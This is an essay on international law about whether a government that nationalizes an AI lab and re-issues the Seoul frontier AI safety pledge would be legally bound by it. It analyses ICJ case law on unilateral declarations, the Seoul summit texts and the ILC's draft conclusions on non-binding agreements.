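A president can bind the state by announcing that a nationalized lab will keep to its risk thresholds, but a court would still have to decide whether the president meant to do so. Under the Nuclear Tests judgments, a unilateral declaration binds a state only if the state intended to be bound, and most later claims based on such declarations have failed because the judges did not find that intention.

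Judges look for this intention in what the state said and in the circumstances, not in what its leaders privately wanted. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018), on a dispute between Bolivia and Chile, the Court can establish states' intention to be bound through "an objective examination of all the evidence" even if they never expressly accepted a legal commitment. The Court was discussing agreements there, but it then judged Chile's own declarations in much the same way.

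A government can therefore bind itself with a solemn promise it secretly plans to break. It can also sincerely follow a safety policy for decades without becoming legally obliged to, if its officials only described the policy and never promised to follow it.

### Two refusals in 1986

In June 1986 the ICJ decided Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the contras. The US Congress had linked this support to Nicaragua's alleged breach of "solemn commitments" to its own people, to the United States and to the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas. The supposed commitments came from a letter that Nicaragua's revolutionary junta sent to the head of the OAS on 12 July 1979, shortly before taking power, enclosing a "Plan to secure peace". The junta listed its aims, said that it intended an orderly transition and respect for human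 rights, and invited the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to visit. It also planned to hold free elections, as the region's foreign ministers had recommended.

The International Court of Justice accepted that a state can bind itself even on how it holds elections, but it found nothing in the documents to suggest that the junta had intended a legal undertaking. The junta had said clearly that Nicaraguans would decide their country's domestic policy, whatever supervision it invited. The Court described the promise of elections as "an essentially political pledge", made to the OAS and to the people of Nicaragua, who were to benefit first.

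The United States had taken no part in this stage of the case and had never made the argument to the Court as a legal one, so the judges rejected it without hearing anyone defend it. Their reasoning still applies fairly well to a re-issued AI pledge. A government may bind itself on how it runs its own lab, but it will probably present the pledge as part of its political program and address it first to its own citizens.

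The second case arose from a border war between Mali and Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, which broke out in December 1974. Four African states formed a commission to mediate. On 11 April 1975 Mali's head of state told the news agency France-Presse that his country could not justify fighting for "a scrap of territory 150 kilometres long". Even if the commission objectively decided that the frontier passed through Bamako, Mali's capital, he said, "my Government will comply with the decision". Two months later the commission's legal experts proposed a line. Burkina Faso argued in the case that Mali had bound itself in advance to accept it. Mali answered that the commission had no power to decide anything, and dismissed the head of state's remark as "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

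A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) rejected Burkina Faso's argument without deciding whether the president had been joking. He had not been negotiating with Upper Volta when he spoke. He had also addressed nobody in particular, which the chamber thought called for "even greater caution". Above all, the two countries could have accepted the commission's conclusions by "the normal method", a formal agreement binding each to the other. The chamber thought France's position in 1974 had been different, because France could hardly have negotiated terms with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful.

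Mali's president had the authority to bind his country, and "will comply" is firmer than anything the French foreign minister told the General Assembly in 1974. The claim that Mali was bound failed because of the circumstances in which he spoke. The chamber distinguished France's case on the ground that France could hardly have negotiated an agreement without weakening its legal position. That is generous to the 1974 Court, since states often sign agreements that expressly reserve their legal positions, and France could have done the same. The chamber's caution about statements without a particular recipient is also hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Tests judgments, in which France bound itself by speaking to the whole world. The two are perhaps consistent if a promise to everyone needs stronger evidence of intent from its circumstances, such as the two lawsuits that France was facing.

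### Decades of willingness in Bolivia v. Chile

Bolivia had more than 400 kilometers of Pacific coast at independence. Chile occupied the coast in a war that began in 1879, and in a treaty of 1904 Bolivia recognized the territory as Chilean "absolutely and in perpetuity". In 2013 Bolivia asked the ICJ to declare that Chile had to negotiate with Bolivia over sovereign access to the sea. Bolivia relied on agreements, unilateral statements Chilean officials had made over most of a century, and several other legal grounds.

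| Date | Speaker or document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Chilean memorandum | Chile was "willing to seek that Bolivia acquire its own outlet to the sea" |
| 1921 | Delegate at the League of Nations | Bolivia could seek direct negotiations; "Chile has never closed that door" |
| 1951 | President Videla | "willingness to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal" |
| September 1975 | President Pinochet | "unchanging purpose of studying" the obstacles that Bolivia faced as a landlocked country |
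| December 1975 | Diplomatic note | Chile "would be willing to negotiate" over a strip of land, in exchange for an equal area |
| 1979 | Representative at the OAS | Chile had "always been willing to negotiate" |

Bolivia argued that presidents and foreign ministers had made many of these statements, that the statements had a clear and precise aim, and that Bolivia had known of them and accepted them. It said Chile could not now dismiss them as politics. Chile replied that a state relying on another's unilateral statement carries a heavy burden of proof. It said its officials had chosen their words carefully, and that a statement of willingness to negotiate did not show an intention to be legally bound to do so. Chile also argued that a state's intention to be bound must be manifest when the stakes for that state are highest.

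In two paragraphs of *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), the International Court of Justice found that Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate but had not undertaken a legal obligation to do so, and it saw no evidence in the circumstances that Chile had intended one. The Court did not address Chile's argument about high stakes, which a government with a powerful AI model might well want to repeat. The argument has some force, because a state is unlikely to give up control over something vital in a passing remark. But other states also have a great deal at stake, which makes them more likely to ask for a binding promise and to treat a clear promise as binding.

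Bolivia also lost on its other grounds, including estoppel, and the Court held that combining them made no difference. The Chilean statements show the limit of the ILC's view that several declarations can together create a commitment. Repetition can make a promise firmer, but it doesn't turn an offer to talk into a promise. If a government said every year that it was "willing to pause" its nationalized lab's work if other countries did the same, it would probably, like Chile, not be bound.

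### Promises made before a tribunal

Judges have been much readier to find a commitment when a government's representatives were speaking to them. An early example after 1974 is a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel's December 1999 report on Sections 301 to 310 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which allow the US Trade Representative to investigate other countries' trade practices and retaliate against them. WTO rules forbid a member to determine that another has broken them before the WTO's dispute procedure is finished. The European Communities complained that the statute allowed such early determinations, and the panel agreed that its wording posed a serious threat of them.

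The US government had already told Congress, in a statement accompanying the law implementing the WTO agreements, that it would base its determinations on the results of WTO proceedings. American representatives confirmed this without conditions in response to the panel's "very insistent questions". The panel warned that a state should not normally be legally affected by the casual words of one of its many representatives, or by something a lawyer says in the heat of argument. But the Americans had spoken deliberately and for the record, repeated the point in writing and confirmed it at a second hearing. They had ample opportunity to retract it, and the panel was satisfied that they wanted every WTO member to rely on it. The panel therefore accepted that the United States had given an undertaking, and on that basis found no breach.

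The panel's decision is less helpful to someone relying on an AI pledge than it seems. The panel stated that the American undertaking created no new obligation, because the WTO treaty already bound the United States. The promise of free passage through the Suez Canal also rested on a treaty. Jamaica, a third party in the case, had doubted that such an undertaking by the United States was worth much, since in its view the treaty itself had not stopped the United States from acting alone.

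The ruling is more useful for showing how a domestic policy can become an international undertaking. The panel said the American statements brought a policy first announced at home into an international forum. A government that has ordered its lab to follow the pledge could do something similar by confirming the order on the record to other states.

At the ICJ, promises of this kind usually come up when one state asks for provisional measures, which are orders protecting its rights until the final judgment. The other state may then offer an undertaking, hoping the Court will see no need for an order. In *Not a Moot Point*, Ramsden (2026) examines five human rights cases in which the defending state tried this.

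In the earliest of the five, in 2009, Belgium wanted to keep Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, in Senegal until he could be tried for torture. Senegal's president had said in a radio interview that the country could lift Habré's house arrest if it did not find the money for a trial. At the hearing, Judge Christopher Greenwood asked both sides whether a declaration might settle the matter, and Senegal declared in open court that it would not let Habré leave while the case was pending. The Court then declined to issue an order.

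Australia gave a more detailed promise in 2014. The previous December, its intelligence service had seized documents from the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste, which was in arbitration with Australia over a treaty on the Timor Sea. Australia's attorney-general had already given several assurances about the documents, but at the ICJ hearing on 20 January, Timor-Leste complained that these were not internationally binding. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Keith* recounts that this complaint led Australia to file a new written undertaking the next day. In it, the attorney-general promised that no part of the government would receive the material for any purpose connected with the arbitration, the ICJ case or negotiations over the sea's resources. Australia's representative added that the attorney-general had the authority to bind the country under both Australian and international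 law.

The International Court of Justice (2014) had no reason to think that Australia would break its undertaking. It held that a state's good faith "is to be presumed" once it has made such a commitment. But the attorney-general had kept the right to use the documents for national security, and the Court feared that their contents might then reach other people. It therefore ordered Australia to keep the documents under seal. In his dissenting opinion, Judge Greenwood (2014) considered the undertaking legally binding and sufficient protection by itself.

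A government that re-issued an AI pledge would very likely add a national security exception. Australia's experience suggests that a promise with such an exception can still be a commitment. But the exception makes the promise less valuable, and for an AI lab it might cover the military and intelligence uses that worry other governments most.

The clearest finding of this kind came in 2023. More than 100,000 ethnic Armenians left Nagorno-Karabakh after Azerbaijan's military operation there that September, and Armenia asked the Court for protective orders. At a public hearing on 12 October, Azerbaijan's agent, its representative in the case, read out its undertakings. Azerbaijan would "do all in its power" to ensure the residents' security, their supplies of food and medicine, and the safe return of those who wanted to come back. It would also protect cultural monuments and keep identity and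 property records.

The International Court of Justice (2023) held that these undertakings "are binding and create legal obligations for Azerbaijan". It explained in one sentence that Azerbaijan's agent had made them publicly before the Court, in detail, and in response to the situation of the people concerned. Because the undertakings reduced the risk without removing it, the Court also ordered measures of its own, by thirteen votes to two. It told Azerbaijan to report within eight weeks on how it was carrying out the undertakings and the measures.

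Ramsden criticizes the Court for judging states' intentions case by case and often opaquely. He would prefer explicit criteria like those of the European Court of Human Rights, because a state accused of grave abuses can use a well-timed promise to avoid scrutiny. He sees a gradual move away from the trust the Court showed France in 1974, and the reporting duty it placed on Azerbaijan supports this view. The Azerbaijan finding is too brief to show which of the features the Court mentioned were essential, so it is hard to predict how the Court would treat a statement made outside a courtroom.

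### What the successful claims had in common

In each of these cases where judges found a commitment, another state was already complaining about the conduct the promise covered. Timor-Leste wanted its documents kept confidential, and Australia promised to keep them from the officials who could use them against Timor-Leste. A live dispute gives a general statement a definite purpose and makes it harder for a government to say later that it was only describing its plans. But a dispute is not enough by itself. Bolivia had been pressing Chile for decades, and Chile's officials still never went beyond saying they were willing to talk.

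The dispute also helps identify whom a declaration was meant for. France addressed its statements to the world, but Australia and New Zealand were waiting for an answer. The WTO panel noted that the American statements had explicit recipients, unlike the declarations in the Nuclear Tests cases. Some scholars had criticized those judgments for giving effect to declarations addressed to everyone.

A formal setting matters because officials prepare for it. A government's lawyers will normally have approved what its agent reads out at the ICJ, and the agent knows that the judges may act on it. An interview or press conference gives much less assurance of either, although the French president's press conference of July 1974 contributed to a binding promise. A unilateral undertaking is also the natural way for a state to bind itself at a hearing, since there may be no time to negotiate an agreement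 before the judges rule. Mali and Upper Volta had time and were already meeting each other, so the chamber could ask why they had not signed an agreement.

The speaking state's attitude in court may matter as much as any of this. Australia, Azerbaijan and the United States all wanted the judges to rely on their promises, because this might spare them an order or an adverse ruling. Mali and Chile denied that they had promised anything, and they won. France stayed away in 1974 and did not argue either way. Judges in these cases, which date from 1974 onward, never held a state to a public statement after it had told them that the statement was not a commitment. Judges did hold Norway to its foreign minister's words on Greenland in 1933, although Norway disputed their effect, but he had spoken in a private meeting, in answer to a direct request from Denmark. A government accused of breaking an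 AI pledge would almost certainly deny that it was bound, so the promises states made in court are a poor guide to how such a case would go.

### A re-issued pledge that keeps the word "voluntary"

Suppose a government nationalizes a lab and publishes the Seoul pledge as its own. It replaces the company's name with "the government" but still describes the commitments as voluntary. It has no dispute with another country at the time, and no other government has asked for a promise.

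The natural reading is that the government has announced a policy. The companies used "voluntary" at Seoul to show that they accepted no legal duty, and a government that copied the word would know this. If it also kept the companies' right to change their approach, it would be even harder to argue that it had given up that freedom. The audience would mostly be voters, customers and the lab's staff, much as the Nicaraguan junta's promise of elections was mainly for Nicaraguans. If the government had wanted to owe other states a duty, it could have offered them an agreement.

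An official title would not necessarily change this. Gabon had put forward the Bata Convention as a border treaty with Equatorial Guinea, but in May 2025 the ICJ declined to treat it as binding. According to the Lexpera Blog, a Turkish legal site, the Court considered the document's form as well as the absence of later conduct and of any clear sign that both sides intended to be bound. Although a declaration requires the intention of only one state, a court could similarly look at what the government did after it published the pledge. If the government never mentioned the pledge to another state again, that would suggest it had not meant to bind itself.

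The best reply is that "voluntary" may describe only how the commitment came about. Every unilateral declaration is voluntary in the sense that no treaty requires the state to make it, and a freely made promise can still be binding. Governments can write "not legally binding" when they want to exclude legal force, and a court could ask why this one had not done so. In the Seoul text, the companies also "undertake" to develop and deploy their models responsibly. A government that copied this wording would be using firmer language than Chile's officials did.

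The pledge's central promise is also closer to France's than to Chile's. A state needs no partner to refrain from deploying a model, just as France needed none to stop testing in the atmosphere, whereas Chile could not have negotiated without Bolivia. An agreement may also be unavailable, because a rival might refuse to sign one or the government might refuse to negotiate on the ground that other countries have no say over its lab. The government would then be in a position similar to the one the 1986 chamber ascribed to France, and a unilateral declaration would be the obvious way to give an assurance.

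If the state simply re-issues the lab's pledge, the argument that it did not mean to be bound is slightly stronger. The government would be undertaking to follow commitments that it calls voluntary in the same sentence. When the wording leaves real doubt, the restrictive interpretation that the International Court of Justice called for in 1974 favors the state's freedom. The circumstances would not remove the doubt, since no other state had complained or asked for a promise.

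The second argument would be much stronger if the government sent the pledge to another state in response to a protest. For example, a neighboring state might protest that the lab is about to release a model capable of attacking its power grid, and ask for an assurance that this will not happen. If the foreign minister replied with the re-issued pledge and a note stating that the government "will not deploy any model above these thresholds", there would be a dispute, an addressee and a deliberate answer. The word "voluntary" in the pledge would then be weak evidence against the intention expressed in the note. The government could still avoid being bound by adding that it was stating its present policy and accepting no legal obligation.

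## What governments promised in their own AI summit statements

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' pledge, ministers at Seoul issued their own statement on the same dangers, but they did not promise other states to hold back dangerous models. If they had, a later takeover of a lab would matter much less, because the state would owe that duty whoever owned the lab. A court interpreting a re-issued pledge would still look at what the government had said before. Governments have said much about AI since 2023, nearly always in words that commit them to very little.

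### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. The home governments of all 16 original signatories of the pledge joined the statement, except China, where Zhipu.ai is based. The ministers used different verbs in different parts of the statement.

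| Part | Verb | What the ministers attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "recognize" | Their role in setting up frameworks for managing risk; the severe risks some models could pose |
| Safety | "acknowledge" | The "necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable AI agents |
| Safety | "affirm" | The importance of acting consistently with existing international law; the role of AI safety institutes |
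| Safety | "encourage" | Accountability and transparency among developers and others |
| Safety | "plan to" | Sharing best practices and test data "as appropriate" |
| Safety | "aim towards" | Compatible safety work across countries |
| Innovation | "are committed" | Easier access to AI resources for small firms, universities and individuals |
| Inclusivity | "are committed" | AI education; advances in AI technology |
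| Way forward | "resolve", "plan to" | Further scientific reports on AI risk; work on risk thresholds |

Most of the safety language expresses the ministers' views. A government that recognizes a risk has not said what it will do about it. The plan to share test data is closer to a promise, but the phrase "as appropriate" lets each government decide what to share.

The ministers used the firmer phrase "we are committed" four times, always about innovation or inclusivity and never about safety. This contrast is only modest evidence, because different officials may have drafted the different parts, and a commitment to "supporting an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation" would hardly be enforceable either. Still, the text does not support an argument that safety was the area in which the governments bound themselves.

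The ministers ended with a plan to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They did not say what any government would do once a model reached a threshold, and the joint statement at Paris contained no thresholds. The UK Government's website introduced the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024) as a text in which countries "agree concrete steps". This is stronger than anything the ministers wrote about safety, and a court would start from the ministers' words.

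### Developers and secret models

The ministers did not mention the companies' pledge, but in paragraph 1.5 they reaffirmed "the particular responsibility of developers for the safety of these systems". They had in mind developers other than their own governments. After a takeover, the government would be the developer, and a foreign government could cite that sentence against it. That would be a fair political argument but a weak legal one, because the ministers did not say what the responsibility requires or that they would assume it themselves.

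One government, the United Arab Emirates, was already in this position. Abu Dhabi's state-owned Technology Innovation Institute signed the companies' pledge on 21 May, and the country joined the ministers' statement on 22 May. The two texts have different contents, and neither connects the lab's commitments with the state's. The documents show no sign that anyone at Seoul believed a state-owned lab's pledge was also the state's, though perhaps nobody considered the question.

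Paragraph 1.2 matters most for a lab that works in secret. In its first sentence, the ministers recognized their role in setting up frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. That wording seems to exclude a model that a nationalized lab builds for an intelligence agency and that nobody else can buy or use. The next two sentences, on outside testing and on thresholds, refer to models developed in the ministers' countries that could pose severe risks, which would include a secret one. The paragraph as a whole therefore does not exempt a state's own models, though a government could cite the first sentence to argue that it had never offered to regulate them.

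The ministers also described one of the main dangers in a way that suits governments. In paragraph 1.3 they worried about models that could help "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons, which would not cover a state lab that helped its own government's weapons program. The treaties banning those weapons would still apply to the state. The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with those treaties "in accordance with each state's obligations", a phrase that refers to existing duties and adds no new ones.

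### The leaders' Declaration and Statement of Intent

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union had agreed on two shorter texts the day before. All ten countries also joined the ministers' statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three documents, and its introduction describes the Declaration and the ministers' text as signed.

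The leaders mentioned the pledge in paragraph 3 of the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), where they recognized the particular responsibility of organizations that develop frontier AI "and, in this regard, note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". In 2001 the UN General Assembly recorded that "takes note of" and "notes" are neutral terms that express neither approval nor disapproval. The Declaration is not a UN resolution, but the leaders used more approving verbs elsewhere in it. They welcomed their own Statement of Intent in the next paragraph, and later the updated AI principles of the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development. They also wrote that they continued to support implementing the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 governments had issued in 2023.

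By that measure, the leaders did not even endorse the pledge. The South Korean minister who warmly welcomed it at Seoul went further than the heads of government did jointly. A state that later took over a lab could truthfully say that it had noted the pledge in 2024 but never adopted it.

The second text, the Seoul Statement of Intent, concerns cooperation on the science of AI safety and does not mention the companies' pledge. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) published, the leaders express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding, list steps that these "may include", and announce a "shared ambition" to build an international network. The governments kept this promise, though it was probably never legally binding, and the network of government AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

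The Institut de Droit International (1983), a private association of leading international lawyers, considered a text "devoid of any legal import" when states merely indicate their views on an issue at the time of drafting, without wishing to be bound for the future. It made an exception for texts that have created an estoppel. A government might argue estoppel if it had changed its own plans because of the Statement of Intent and suffered as a result. It would have to identify a clear representation on which it had relied, and a list of steps that governments may take is at best a weak one.

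### Why a joint text is tested first as a treaty

Many states negotiated the wording of the Seoul texts together. States that do this and want to be bound would most naturally make an agreement, in which each accepts duties because the others do. A court would therefore first ask whether the text was a treaty, and would consider the rules on unilateral declarations only if someone claimed that one of the states had made a separate promise.

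In a dispute with Turkey over the Aegean seabed, Greece argued that a joint communiqué was an agreement to go to court and that it could now sue alone. The two prime ministers had given the communiqué to the press, unsigned and uninitialled, when they met in Brussels on 31 May 1975. It said they had "decided" that the two countries' problems should be resolved by negotiation and, as regards the continental shelf, "by the International Court at The Hague". Turkey answered that a joint communiqué is not an agreement, and that if it were, Turkey at least would have had to ratify it.

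The International Court of Justice (1978) knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being an international agreement, so it looked at the communiqué's "actual terms" and "the particular circumstances in which it was drawn up". The strong word "decided" helped Greece, but the circumstances did not. In February 1975 Turkey had said it was willing to take the dispute to the Court jointly, after talks on the terms. In March its prime minister told parliament that the talks would concern a special agreement defining the case. At a meeting in Rome less than two weeks before the Brussels communiqué, Greece produced a draft of that agreement, and the Turkish delegation said it was not ready to discuss it. Given this history, the Court saw no change in Turkey's position in the communiqué. It held by twelve votes to two that it had no jurisdiction, according to its press release on *Aegean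 Sea Continental Shelf* (1978).

Bahrain tried a similar defense and lost. Its foreign minister had signed minutes at Doha on 25 December 1990 with his counterparts from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and Bahrain described them as a simple record of negotiations. The International Court of Justice rejected that description in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994). The minutes recorded what the ministers had "agreed". They reaffirmed earlier obligations, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, and dealt with how the dispute could go to the Court after that. They therefore listed "the commitments to which the Parties have consented" rather than merely summarizing a discussion.

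Bahrain's minister stated that he had never thought he was signing a binding agreement, and that under Bahrain's constitution he could not have signed one with immediate effect. The Court found it unnecessary to examine his intentions, because he had signed minutes recording commitments, some of which applied at once, and could not say afterward that he had meant only a political understanding. Qatar's six-month delay in registering the minutes with the United Nations also made no difference.

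The Seoul statement contains very little that could be an obligation. No government accepted a deadline, a procedure or a limit on what it may build. The nearest equivalent to the Doha minutes is the plan to produce proposals on thresholds before Paris, and the ministers called that an ambition. If the statement did contain an obligation, a minister who joined it could not avoid that obligation by explaining later that everyone understood the text to be political. The American government applies a similar test to its own texts. Under State Department criteria that the U.S. Coast Guard reproduces in its instructions, undertakings do not normally count as international agreements if they are vague or very general and there is no way to judge whether a state has performed them.

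A state can in principle make a promise to the whole world in a joint statement. But a government that did not intend the statement's words to bind it toward the other participating states is unlikely to have intended the same words to bind it toward everyone else. A separate promise would be easier to find if a government had added its own statement, for example if a minister had told the Seoul meeting that their country would regard the thresholds as binding on its own labs.

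### The ILC's current work on non-binding agreements

The International Law Commission (ILC) is now studying texts like these. In 2023 it took up the topic of "non-legally binding international agreements", with Mathias Forteau of France as special rapporteur. In 2025 it could not debate Forteau's second report in full session because it had to shorten its meetings (International Law Commission 2025). Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* attributes the shortened meetings to the UN's funding crisis. The ILC debated the report in May 2026, and its members provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on 5 June, according to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

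Forteau aims to help officials tell such agreements from treaties. Under draft conclusion 4, whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' intention, which they may state expressly. If they do not, others can establish it from a set of indicators assessed as a whole, case by case. Forteau is to propose these indicators, the part most useful for reading the Seoul texts, in 2027.

Draft conclusion 5 deals with texts that expressly say they are not binding. Forteau had proposed that such a statement should be "sufficient" to show what the participants intended, but the members changed this to "normally sufficient". Fife (2026), who chaired the committee that drafted the conclusions, explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that other provisions might contradict the statement, as when states call a text non-binding and then provide for the settlement of disputes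 under it. Some members thought the statement should create a presumption against legal force, and others opposed presumptions altogether.

None of the three Seoul texts contains a clause denying legal force. Fife reports that some ILC members thought nobody should conclude that a text is binding because it lacks such a clause. On that view, the omission doesn't show that the governments left the question open, even though governments had been much more explicit at Helsinki in 1975. American and other Western delegates said during that conference that the Final Act involved no legal commitment, and *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* reports no evidence that any other signatory disagreed. The ILC members' caution also weakens an argument that other states might make about a re-issued pledge, that a government which wanted to avoid legal force would have said so.

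The draft conclusions would not cover the re-issue itself, because they apply to written agreements between states or international organizations, and a government that publishes a pledge alone has not made an agreement with anyone. They could cover some agreements made by a nationalized lab. The members included agreements made by government organs and by the "agencies or instrumentalities" of a state, and deliberately left out private entities. If OpenAI today arranged with a foreign safety institute to share test results, the arrangement would fall outside the project. After a takeover, the same arrangement might fall within it if the lab had become an agency of the state. The arrangement could be non-binding in either case.

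The members have postponed the hardest question, which is what legal consequences a non-binding agreement can still have. They broadly accept that states may use such an agreement to interpret a treaty. According to Santalova, they were more cautious about estoppel and good faith, the two ideas a disappointed government would most want to rely on.

The International Law Commission's conclusions are provisional and not meant to be prescriptive, and members may return to some of the wording, but they confirm that the approach of 1978 and 1994 is still standard. The Commission issued its annual report on 14 September (International Law Commission, 2026), and governments began to debate it in the General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October (Sixth Committee, *Report of the International Law Commission*, 2026). Fife noted that even a label such as "memorandum of understanding" does not decide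 whether a text is a treaty. In 2017, the ICJ had treated a memorandum between Kenya and Somalia as a treaty.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Seoul texts are typical of governments' joint statements on AI. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration that used verbs such as "affirm" and "resolve". They included China, which did not join the Seoul texts. The signatories said that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and the ministers at Seoul later "reaffirmed" the responsibility of developers.

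At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 signatories supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, using the same noncommittal verb as the leaders at Seoul. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Both governments signed the next declaration, at New Delhi in February 2026, along with China and more than 80 other participants. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments on safety and described its main initiatives as voluntary.

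Some governments refused to sign at Paris even though signing would have created no legal duty. Governments evidently think that even a political text burdens them with expectations at home and abroad, and they read the wording before they sign. It is therefore reasonable to assume that they also chose the mild verbs in the Seoul texts deliberately.

Military AI shows the same preference more openly. In February 2023 the State Department proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it described as a set of non-legally binding guidelines. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the *American Journal of International Law*, sets this beside the talks on autonomous weapons that have been going on in Geneva under a 1980 weapons convention. A clear majority of states there wanted a binding instrument. The United States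 opposed one, and because the group decides by consensus, the results had been modest. In May 2023 the United States and six other countries offered "draft articles" of their own, which restated what existing law already required. Six of those seven countries were among the ten whose leaders agreed on the Seoul Declaration a year later. (The seventh was Poland.)

These governments could have chosen a binding form. On 17 May 2024, four days before the leaders met at Seoul, the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention, a treaty that the United States, Canada and Japan had helped to negotiate. The Council has 46 European member states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention on the day it opened for signature that September. The governments knew it was a treaty, although signing does not yet oblige a state to carry out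 a treaty that it still has to ratify.

The convention requires parties to take measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy. These duties apply to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so they would cover a nationalized lab more directly than a private one, for which each party has some choice of method. However, besides its exception for national security, the convention excludes national defense altogether and exempts most research on systems not yet in use. It would therefore largely not cover the secret models that would worry other states most.

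### How a court might use this record

If one of the Seoul governments nationalized a lab and reissued the lab's safety pledge, the government's lawyers would probably begin with the record just described. They would argue that the government has for years spoken about AI safety in political texts, and that it negotiated a treaty when it wanted legal obligations. They could cite the Burkina Faso and Mali case, in which the availability of a formal agreement counted against finding a binding promise.

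The argument is good but incomplete. The Council of Europe's convention contains no thresholds for dangerous models, and China took no part in negotiating it. A government could not have reassured Beijing about what its lab would deploy by ratifying that treaty, so the treaty's existence would be weak evidence of what the government meant by a unilateral promise.

A court could make better use of the summit texts by following the Aegean case, where the Court started from Turkey's known position and asked whether the communiqué showed any change. If the government re-issued the pledge with a preface in which it "recognizes" the risks and "affirms" the importance of the lab's thresholds, it would be using the same kind of language as at Seoul, and there would be no reason to find a new legal commitment. If the government wrote that it "undertakes" to keep every model below the thresholds, the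 change would be plain. Its past caution would then count against it, because officials who had avoided such words at every summit could not easily claim to have used them by accident.

The promise itself would have to change. A government might announce its re-issued pledge as a historic step, much as Britain announced "concrete steps" in 2024, and still publish a text in the old style. It might also keep the old limits on scope. The leaders' two texts, like the ministers', refer in places to AI systems that are "commercially and publicly available", and an official adapting a company's pledge for government use could copy the phrase without much thought. The promise would then cover the lab's chatbot but not the systems it was building for the army. Other governments would need to check that the wording covered every model the lab trained, whether or not anyone outside the state could use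 it.

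## Whether the pledge's wording is specific enough to bind a state

Under Principle 7, a unilateral declaration creates obligations "only if it is stated in clear and specific terms". The Seoul text had to suit 16 very different companies, and much of it is loosely worded. A state might therefore owe nothing under most of the pledge's clauses, even if its president signed a re-issued version, meant to be bound by it and sent it to every other government.

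### Unclear words and doubtful words

Under the International Law Commission's Principle 7, a declaration binds a state only if its wording is clear and specific. If the extent of the obligation is in doubt, a court must read it restrictively, in favor of the state's freedom. A government that promised only to be "responsible" with AI would therefore not be bound. If it promised not to release models that can design a pandemic virus, it might well be bound, but a court would hesitate to apply "release" to a model that only the army uses.

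A court starts with the text and reads it together with its context and circumstances. The Commission borrowed this approach from the Vienna Convention's rule on interpreting treaties, because the text best reflects what the state intended. The analogy to treaties is incomplete, however. In 1998, in a fisheries dispute between Spain and Canada, the ICJ held that the Convention's rules apply to declarations accepting its jurisdiction only as far as they suit the special character of such declarations. The parties to a treaty have usually negotiated its wording, so a narrow reading may deprive one of them of something it bargained for. A state that makes a unilateral declaration has often received nothing in return, which is a reason to hold it only to what it plainly promised. The Commission also calls for "great circumspection", including when a declaration has no specific addressee, and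 a re-issued pledge would probably have none.

Several French officials made the 1974 statements over four months, in different words and with different qualifications. But the statements all concerned one kind of act, a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and other states could detect whether France had carried one out. An informal promise can still be specific enough if the promised act is clear. The Rwandan justice minister's word "shortly", by contrast, left even the timing open.

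### The pledge clause by clause

Suppose that a government takes the text in AGORA's copy, replaces "organisations" with "the government" and changes nothing else.

| Part | What the government would promise | Words that weaken it | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Responsible development; a published safety framework | "voluntary"; approaches "may evolve" | Whether it published a framework and explained any changes |
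| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life | "as appropriate"; "should consider" | Whether it made an assessment before deployment |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor them | "deemed intolerable", without saying by whom | Whether thresholds exist, with reasons and examples |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | "Articulate" | Whether it published an explanation |
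| IV | To set out procedures; in the extreme, not to develop or deploy | "if they assess"; "cannot be applied" | Whether it went ahead against its own assessment |
| VII | To be open about how it carries out the pledge | Exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | Whether it published anything substantial |

For the most part, a court could check only whether a state had produced the required documents. A state that deployed a model without any risk assessment would breach commitment I. But a court would struggle to find a thin assessment inadequate, because the signatories wrote only that assessments "should consider" certain things. Similarly, a state could comply with commitment III by publishing a poor plan.

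The opening contains the text's only deadline, which requires a safety framework to be published by the summit in France, held in February 2025. A government that copied the sentence today would be promising to meet a deadline that had already passed. A court might conclude that the duty was due immediately, or that the government had not read the text before adopting it.

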